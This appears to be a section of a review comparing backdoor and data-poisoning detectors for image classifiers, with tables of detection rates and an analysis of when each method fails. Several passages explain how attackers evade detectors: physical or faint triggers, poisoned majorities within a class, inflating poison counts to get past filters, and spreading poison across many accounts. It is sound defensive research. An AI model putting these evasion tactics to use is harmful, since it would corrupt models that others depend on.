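Suppose a class has only two references, with features (0, 0) and (10, 0). A clean image at (0, 0) is 5 away from the class average of (5, 0), while a poisoned image at (7, 2) is only 2.8 away, so a ranking by distance would treat the clean image as more suspicious. But if we ignore the small *λ* term, a mixture of the two references can reproduce the clean image exactly, leaving a residual of (0, 0). The closest mixture to the poisoned image is (7, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 2).

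A large residual could also come from an unusual but unpoisoned image that the references don't cover. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share, and examines a class further only if its shift is much stronger than those of other classes. It then removes images from that class whose residuals extend past a threshold in the shared direction, which it sets using the clean references.

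The 2026 tests covered up to 12 attacks on each of three image datasets, most with 1% or 5% of the whole training set poisoned. Each cell gives the average share of poisoned images found, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% |
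| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

SCR always found at least 98% of the poisoned images, and it flagged nothing in the three unpoisoned datasets. After the defender removed the flagged images and retrained, the average attack success rate was below 1%. SPECTRE did much worse than in its original tests, even though it was given the target class and the number of poisoned images.

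The older detectors also had trouble with the attacks they were built for. SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class in the source-specific attack on any of the three datasets. It had worked almost perfectly in a test by Tang and colleagues with the same shares of poisoned and correctly labelled trigger images as the CIFAR-10 test, but their test used a different network and gave SCAn 1,000 clean images instead of 300. Against an attack that gives each image its own invisible trigger, Beatrix found 87.9% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 but only 6.3% on CIFAR-100.

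Individual reconstruction accounts for much of SCR's advantage. When the class average replaced the mixture, detection fell to 90.5%, 77.5% and 44.4% on the three datasets. Comparing the classes is just as important, because without it SCR wrongly flagged around half of clean images.

One drawback is that someone has to check that the reference images are clean, and thirty per class amounts to 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. A 2% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 also removes about 1,000 clean images, a fifth of a class if they all come from the target class. Accuracy on that class after retraining was 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when only the poisoned images were removed. SCR also assumes a single target class, so an attacker with several targets might weaken the comparison between classes.

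### SAGE: starting from known poison

All the methods so far treat unusual examples as suspicious. SAGE, a method by Han and colleagues, instead uses a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it needs only 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

Twenty-two images are too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares features directly. The features come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, rather than from the suspect model. The estimated probability that an image is poisoned is a weighted average over the verified images,

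*ĝ* = Σ *e*^(*τs*ⱼ)*g*ⱼ / Σ *e*^(*τs*ⱼ),

where *s*ⱼ is the similarity to verified image *j*, and *g*ⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant *τ* determines how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes any image for which *ĝ* is at least 0.5.

Suppose *τ* is 13 and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned references and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned reference then has *e*^(13 × 0.2) ≈ 13.5 times the weight of a clean one, so *ĝ* = 27/(27 + 20) ≈ 0.57, and SAGE removes the image. If the similarity to the poisoned references were 0.85, *ĝ* would be about 0.41 and SAGE would keep the image.

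SAGE worked best on targeted poisoning without a trigger, where it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average. It was less successful against four clean-label backdoor attacks, which each poisoned 10% of the target class, or 1% of the whole set. The last three attacks in the table add a chosen trigger to whichever target-class images help the attack most.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | After SPECTRE | After SAGE |
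|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Selected images, patch | 89.7% | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Selected images, blend | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| Selected images, sinusoid | 93.7% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

Han and colleagues describe SAGE as the only defence they tested that effectively suppresses these attacks without discarding too much data. It reduced attack success in every case and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. But the backdoor still worked 27% to 46% of the time, which leaves it dangerous.

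Finding two poisoned images may also be difficult. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a perfect inspector would have to examine about 200 images on average to find them. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images with subtle changes and correct labels. With that miss rate, an inspector would have to examine about 1,400 images. SAGE is therefore most useful after an incident has exposed some poisoned images.

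### Two methods that do not inspect training data

All of these methods need the training set, so a customer who buys only the finished model can't use them. Researchers often compare them with two defences that need only the model and some clean inputs.

*Neural Cleanse* tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to every clean image. If most labels require changing 60 to 80 pixels but one requires only nine, the model probably has a backdoor for that label. According to Han and colleagues, the method uses 1,000 clean images.

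*STRIP*, the blending test that Xin and Lv adapted to audio, was designed for images and checks inputs as they arrive. It measures the uncertainty of the model's prediction for each blend by the entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each class. If the model gives four classes equal probability, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger keeps the target label at 97% and the other three classes at 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. STRIP rejects inputs whose blends have low average entropy.

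Neural Cleanse and STRIP both rely on the trigger working on any image, but the trigger of a source-specific backdoor does not. Tang and colleagues tested both methods on such backdoors in the road-sign models. When set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes, Neural Cleanse also wrongly flagged 95.3% of the clean ones. When set to catch 95% of inputs carrying the trigger, STRIP also rejected 75.4% of clean inputs.

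### What each method needs and returns

| Method | Main use | Clean or verified examples needed | Other requirements | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Fixed triggers with wrong labels | None | Training set and a model trained on it | A suspicious group within a class |
| Spectral signatures | Fixed triggers with a strong effect on the features | None | The same, plus an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples | A ranking of the examples in each class |
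| SPECTRE | Few poisoned examples, or several triggers | None | The same, plus an assumed number of poisoned examples | The likely target class and a ranking of its examples |
| SCAn | Source-specific triggers | 1,000 images in the main comparison | Training set and model, with similar variation in every class | Poisoned classes, each divided into two groups |
| Beatrix | Dynamic triggers | Some from each class (30 in the 2026 tests) | Training set and model | Suspicious examples |
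| Tamang's combined score | Fixed triggers with wrong labels | None | Training set and model | One suspicion score per example |
| SCR | Many kinds of trigger, with one target class | 30 per class | Training set and model | Suspicious examples in the flagged classes |
| SAGE | Clean-label poisoning | 20 clean and two poisoned images for CIFAR-10 | Training set and a network trained on separate data | A probability of poisoning for each example |
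| Neural Cleanse | Small triggers that work on every class | About 1,000 | Model only | A suspected target label and an approximate trigger |
| STRIP | Triggers that work on every class and survive blending | A set of clean inputs to blend | Model only | A decision to accept or reject each new input |

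## When does feature-space detection fail?

Most of these detectors assume that poisoned examples lie apart from honest examples with the same label and make up a minority of their class. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues call the first condition latent separability in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). Guo and colleagues put activation clustering's limit at a poisoned share of 30% of the class or less.

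### Real objects

Wenger and colleagues tested four defences on face recognition networks that they had backdoored using everyday objects as triggers. Neural Cleanse examines only the model, so the table gives the share of backdoored models it flagged. For the other three defences, the table gives the share of photographs containing the trigger that were caught.

| Trigger | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | STRIP | Neural Cleanse |
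|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 43% | 44% | 34% | 60% |
| Sunglasses | 47% | 41% | 41% | 10% |
| Tattoo, outline | 54% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 48% | 44% | 21% | 0% |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 39% | 30% |
| Bandana | 42% | 45% | 39% | 0% |

Activation clustering flagged 58% to 74% of clean photographs and was more likely to flag a clean photograph than a poisoned one. Retraining the network without the photographs that spectral signatures flagged lowered attack success by less than two percentage points.

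Wenger and colleagues attribute the failure to overlapping activations. The activations for photographs with and without the trigger had correlations between 0.33 and 0.86, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The researchers suggest that clean photographs already contain features resembling real objects, whereas a digital pattern activates separate neurons.

This explanation is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. If two photographs produce the same activations in 500 neurons and very different activations in 12 others, the correlation can be high even though those 12 neurons separate the photographs perfectly. Similarly, only a few groups of neurons in the BadNets road-sign network responded to the sticker.

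The attack also broke the assumption that poisoned examples are the smaller group, because poisoned photographs made up about 77% of the target class. A defender who discards the smaller group would discard mostly clean photographs, which may be why activation clustering did worse than chance. Spectral signatures has a similar problem, because the class average lies close to the poisoned photographs, so the clean ones look like outliers. The test therefore doesn't show how well either method would detect a physical trigger when only a small share of a class is poisoned.

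### Correct labels and hidden triggers

Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger attack, whose poisoned images have correct labels and don't show the trigger. They assumed the defender knew which class was poisoned. That class had 900 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method flagged 135. It found none of the poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs of classes they tested, and 55 and 8 in the other two.

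Their explanation is that the poisoned and clean images hardly separate in feature space. But if the two were thoroughly mixed, about 15 of the 135 flagged images would be poisoned by chance. Since none were, the poisoned images must have been unusually close to the class average along the direction that the method measures, so a search for extreme examples would miss them.

However, the method can still detect poisoned images that have correct labels. Khaddaj and colleagues tested both detectors on CIFAR-10 attacks with wrong and with correct labels. The table gives the network's accuracy on images with the trigger, so a low figure means the attack works. Accuracy on clean images was about 87%.

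| Attack | No defence | After activation clustering | After spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% of the whole set | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% |
| Wrong labels, 5% of the whole set | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% |
| Correct labels, fewer poisoned images | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| Correct labels, more poisoned images | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% |

Spectral signatures stopped both clean-label attacks in the table and neither of the dirty-label ones, although its inventors developed it for dirty-label attacks. A defense's results against one attack are evidently a poor predictor of its results against another, even on the same dataset. *PiDAn* (2022) also reports that spectral signatures removed less than half of the poisoned images from ImageNet and less than 30% from a set of German road signs.

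### One slightly brighter pixel

A faint trigger may also leave too little trace in the features. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, includes an experiment that added 1,000 airplane photographs to CIFAR-10 under the label "bird". The trigger was a single pixel, always in the same place, made somewhat brighter. The poisoned images made up about 2% of the whole set and 17% of the target class. Even the faintest version of the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

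The researchers made the test easy for activation clustering by applying the method only to the bird class and always discarding the cluster with more poison. For spectral signatures, they set a threshold that flagged half of all clean images. They also tested their own method, cluster impurity.

| Increase in the pixel's brightness (share of the full range) | Spectral signatures: poisoned images found | Activation clustering: poisoned images found | Activation clustering: clean birds flagged | Cluster impurity: poisoned images found |
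|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 44.3% | 62.2% | 57% | 96.2% |
| 0.25 | 47.4% | 76.3% | 40% | 97.9% |
| 0.40 | 61.6% | 84.7% | 36% | 98.5% |

With the faintest trigger, activation clustering was barely better than picking birds at random. The review gives its false-alarm rate as 5.7% of all 50,000 clean images, but every false alarm came from the 5,000 birds, so about 57% of the birds were wrongly flagged. When the researchers plotted the features in a few dimensions, the poisoned images formed a cluster, but clean images surrounded it.

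Cluster impurity uses all the features and allows any number of clusters per class. It then blurs each image slightly and counts how often the network's prediction changes within each cluster. Averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels reduces an increase of 0.25 in one pixel to about 0.06, so the network no longer responds to the trigger and usually correctly classifies the image as an airplane. The method wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of clean images, but it depends on blurring to destroy the trigger, and a trigger such as sunglasses would still be visible after blurring.

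All three methods did well on more visible pixel patterns like those Tran and colleagues used. But Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the defender will rely on separation in feature space can design an attack that avoids this separation.

### When poison is rare

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned examples while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. It flags 90 of the 100 poisoned examples and misses ten. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean examples, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. The table shows the same detector's results at other poisoning rates.

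| Poisoned share of the whole set | Poisoned examples flagged | Honest examples flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 500 | 2% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 0% | 0 |

The number of flags is weak evidence of an attack, because the detector flags 585 examples at the 1% poisoning rate and 500 when there is no poison. For half of the flags to be correct at the 1% poisoning rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

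A person could check 585 flagged examples by hand. With ten million examples and the same rates, the filter would raise 495,000 false alarms and miss 10,000 poisoned examples. The missed examples could easily be enough for an attack whose success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, like the 250-document attack by Souly and colleagues. An attacker who expected a filter to catch 90% could submit 2,500 poisoned documents so that about 250 remained.

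Detectors can also miss an attack when very little of the data is poisoned. Guo and colleagues describe one such attack on a reinforcement learning system (which learns by trial and error from rewards) that neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures could detect.

Several attackers may also poison the same training set. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) tested established defences, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, against several attacks at once. Every defence failed in some cases. Spectral signatures performed best on CIFAR-10 but failed on German road signs.

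### Honest classes with subgroups

Clean examples can also form separate clusters. The class "car" may contain photographs of whole cars and close-ups of dashboards, which a network may process differently. In the one-pixel experiment, a standard statistical criterion for choosing the number of clusters in each CIFAR-10 class gave a total of 18 across the ten classes, although only one class was poisoned.

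Tamang suspects that subgroups such as visual subclasses or near-duplicate images caused the false alarms on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Only some runs on the same data produced false alarms, so chance during training seems to partly determine whether a subgroup stands out.

Bi and colleagues warn in their review of statistical subgroups that the groups a clustering algorithm finds can look very different simply because the algorithm formed them to be different. A test that uses the same data to find the groups and to measure the gap between them will therefore exaggerate the evidence that they differ. The silhouette score has this weakness because it measures the separation of groups in the same activations used to form them.

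Exclusionary reclassification is less vulnerable because it uses a new network trained without the suspicious group. But it could still flag a clean subgroup that is unlike the rest of its class. If the removed group consisted of all the dashboard photographs, the new network would not have learned to label them as cars. It might give most of them another label, and the defender would wrongly conclude that they were poisoned.

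Such false alarms do more harm than the same number spread at random because they fall on one kind of example. Deleting a random 5% of an employee's photographs would hardly matter, but deleting every photograph taken at night could leave the door system unable to recognise that employee after dark.

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) uses a rule meant to spare natural subgroups. It keeps the whole class if the split is fairly even (with a 35% cut-off) and the class is at most 1.5 times as large as the median class. Otherwise it treats the more compact group as suspicious. The size check would help where Tamang's test found nothing, because the poison in that case had doubled the target class. It does not help against clean-label attacks, which need not change the size of any class.

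### Backdoors that nobody planted

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched 56 ordinary downloaded models for natural backdoors, which arise without any poisoning. It found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

Adding a patch that covered 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier give the same wrong label to 93.8% of 50,000 test images. Adding the word "tomatoes", which probably comes from the name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes, reversed a film-review classifier's output on 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute such weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data.

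A defender cannot remove poisoned examples from the training set, because it contains none. But Tao and colleagues found that a suitable form of retraining could remove the weaknesses they studied while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### An unknown class under a known label

*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack that adds a mislabeled subgroup to a known class. The attacker takes examples of a class that the model is not supposed to know and labels them as one of the known classes. An access control system might then learn to classify a certain group of outsiders as "staff". The attack uses no trigger, so it is data poisoning but not a backdoor.

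In one experiment, each CIFAR-10 class in turn was treated as the unknown class, and all its training images were relabelled as one of the other nine, the target class. Across all 90 combinations, the networks gave the target label to 93.4% of new images from the unknown class. Accuracy on the known classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean networks. On ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time.

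The attack poses several problems for activation clustering. Half of the target class is poisoned in the CIFAR-10 version, so there is no minority to find. Reclassification may not help either, because the correct label does not exist. If an attacker hides horses among the deer, a network retrained without the horses may still call them deer, and they would pass the test. Yang and colleagues point out that finding a cluster does not establish whether it is a legitimate part of the class. (They are not the group that renamed variables in source code.)

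Their detector needs the trained model and 30 clean images of each known class, but no training data. It first uses the clean images to find a typical feature direction *μ*ₖ for each of the *K* known classes. It then searches for an artificial input *z* that minimises

(1/*K*) Σ max(0, cos(*h*(*z*), *μ*ₖ)) + *βH*(*z*).

*h*(*z*) denotes the features of *z*, and the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so the first part is small when *z* resembles none of the known classes. The constant *β* weights *H*(*z*), the entropy of the model's prediction, which is small when the model is confident. A clean model should rarely be confident about an input that resembles no known class. If the search succeeds from any of 64 random starting points, the model has probably learned an unknown class.

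The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect detection. MM-BD, like Neural Cleanse, is an older detector that looks for planted triggers.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| MM-BD | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| New detector | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The new detector is clearly better than these two, but each comparison used only ten clean models, so its false-alarm rate is uncertain. The detector can also produce a rough picture of the hidden class. When the attacker had hidden airplanes, the pictures often showed cross shapes resembling a body and wings.

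### Can anyone tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. Many detectors use methods from robust statistics, which assumes that most of the data come from a known kind of distribution and an attacker supplies the rest. The methods' guarantees depend on knowing what clean data look like, for instance that they follow a normal distribution, and nobody has such a description of photographs.

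Without one, they argue, a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and kept the label "cat". The trained network then tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. A clean dataset could also contain cats in hats, and no detector given only the images and labels could distinguish it from a poisoned dataset with the same contents. An attacker may not need to add anything to the training data. ImageNet already has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to another photograph can be enough to make a network classify it as "tennis ball".

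Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence needs an assumption about the clean data or the attack, and fails when that assumption is false. For instance, some methods assume that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones, which can be false for a clean-label attack.

The argument rules out a detector that works for every possible trigger and dataset, but detection may still work in ordinary cases. Clean datasets rarely contain hundreds of photos with the same white square in the corner, and a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is an error no matter who supplied it. The argument is strongest for clean-label attacks that use natural objects as triggers, because neither the image nor the label is wrong.

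Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let *g*(*k*) be the network's average margin in favour of the given label on examples with a certain feature, when *k* other training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the effect of adding one more example. If a backdoor works, *g* must be low without poison and high with it, so it has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one first.

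For each attack, they estimated these strengths by training 100,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and then removed the examples with the strongest shared effect. In all eight attacks, this restored accuracy on images with the trigger to 83–85%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

Khaddaj and colleagues had to change their method for one attack that poisoned 5% of the whole training set. Half the set already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved this, but a defender who didn't know about the poison might not have noticed the problem. Legitimate features can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues mention that one extra photograph of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a network's accuracy on that breed. Removing a fixed share of the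 examples with the strongest features from a clean training set could therefore delete the rare breeds.

### Information from outside the training set

If images and labels alone can't settle the question, the defender can add other information, such as clean reference data that show what legitimate examples look like. If 2% of trusted cat photographs contain a hat but 12% of a new batch do, the batch is worth inspecting. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* presents a more general test, which checks whether describing the new batch requires a cluster that the trusted batch lacks. The trusted data must cover the range of legitimate examples, though, or unfamiliar ones will look like an attack.

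Provenance records, which show who supplied each example, help with the false alarms. In the earlier calculation, suppose 100 contributors supplied 100 examples each and one supplied all the poison. That contributor would have about 90 flagged examples, and each of the others would have about five. The attacker would be obvious, even though only 15% of the flags were correct. The review recommends filtering by provenance to guard against outsiders but notes that insiders require other kinds of monitoring.

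Limiting how much data each contributor can supply makes a mathematical guarantee possible. Khaddaj and colleagues describe defences that train separate models on separate parts of the data. Suppose 100 such models vote on an image, with 70 votes for "stop sign" and 30 for "speed limit". Each poisoned example is in only one part of the data, so it can change only one vote. A contributor limited to 19 examples could reduce the majority to 51 against 49 but could not change the answer for that image, whatever the trigger looks like and wherever its features lie.

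The guarantee reduces accuracy, because each model learns from only a hundredth of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues write that the reduction is significant and that such defences can guarantee protection against only a very small number of poisoned examples. An attacker can get around the limit and the provenance records by opening many accounts. If the attacker put one poisoned example in each of 100 accounts, every contributor would have about six flags.
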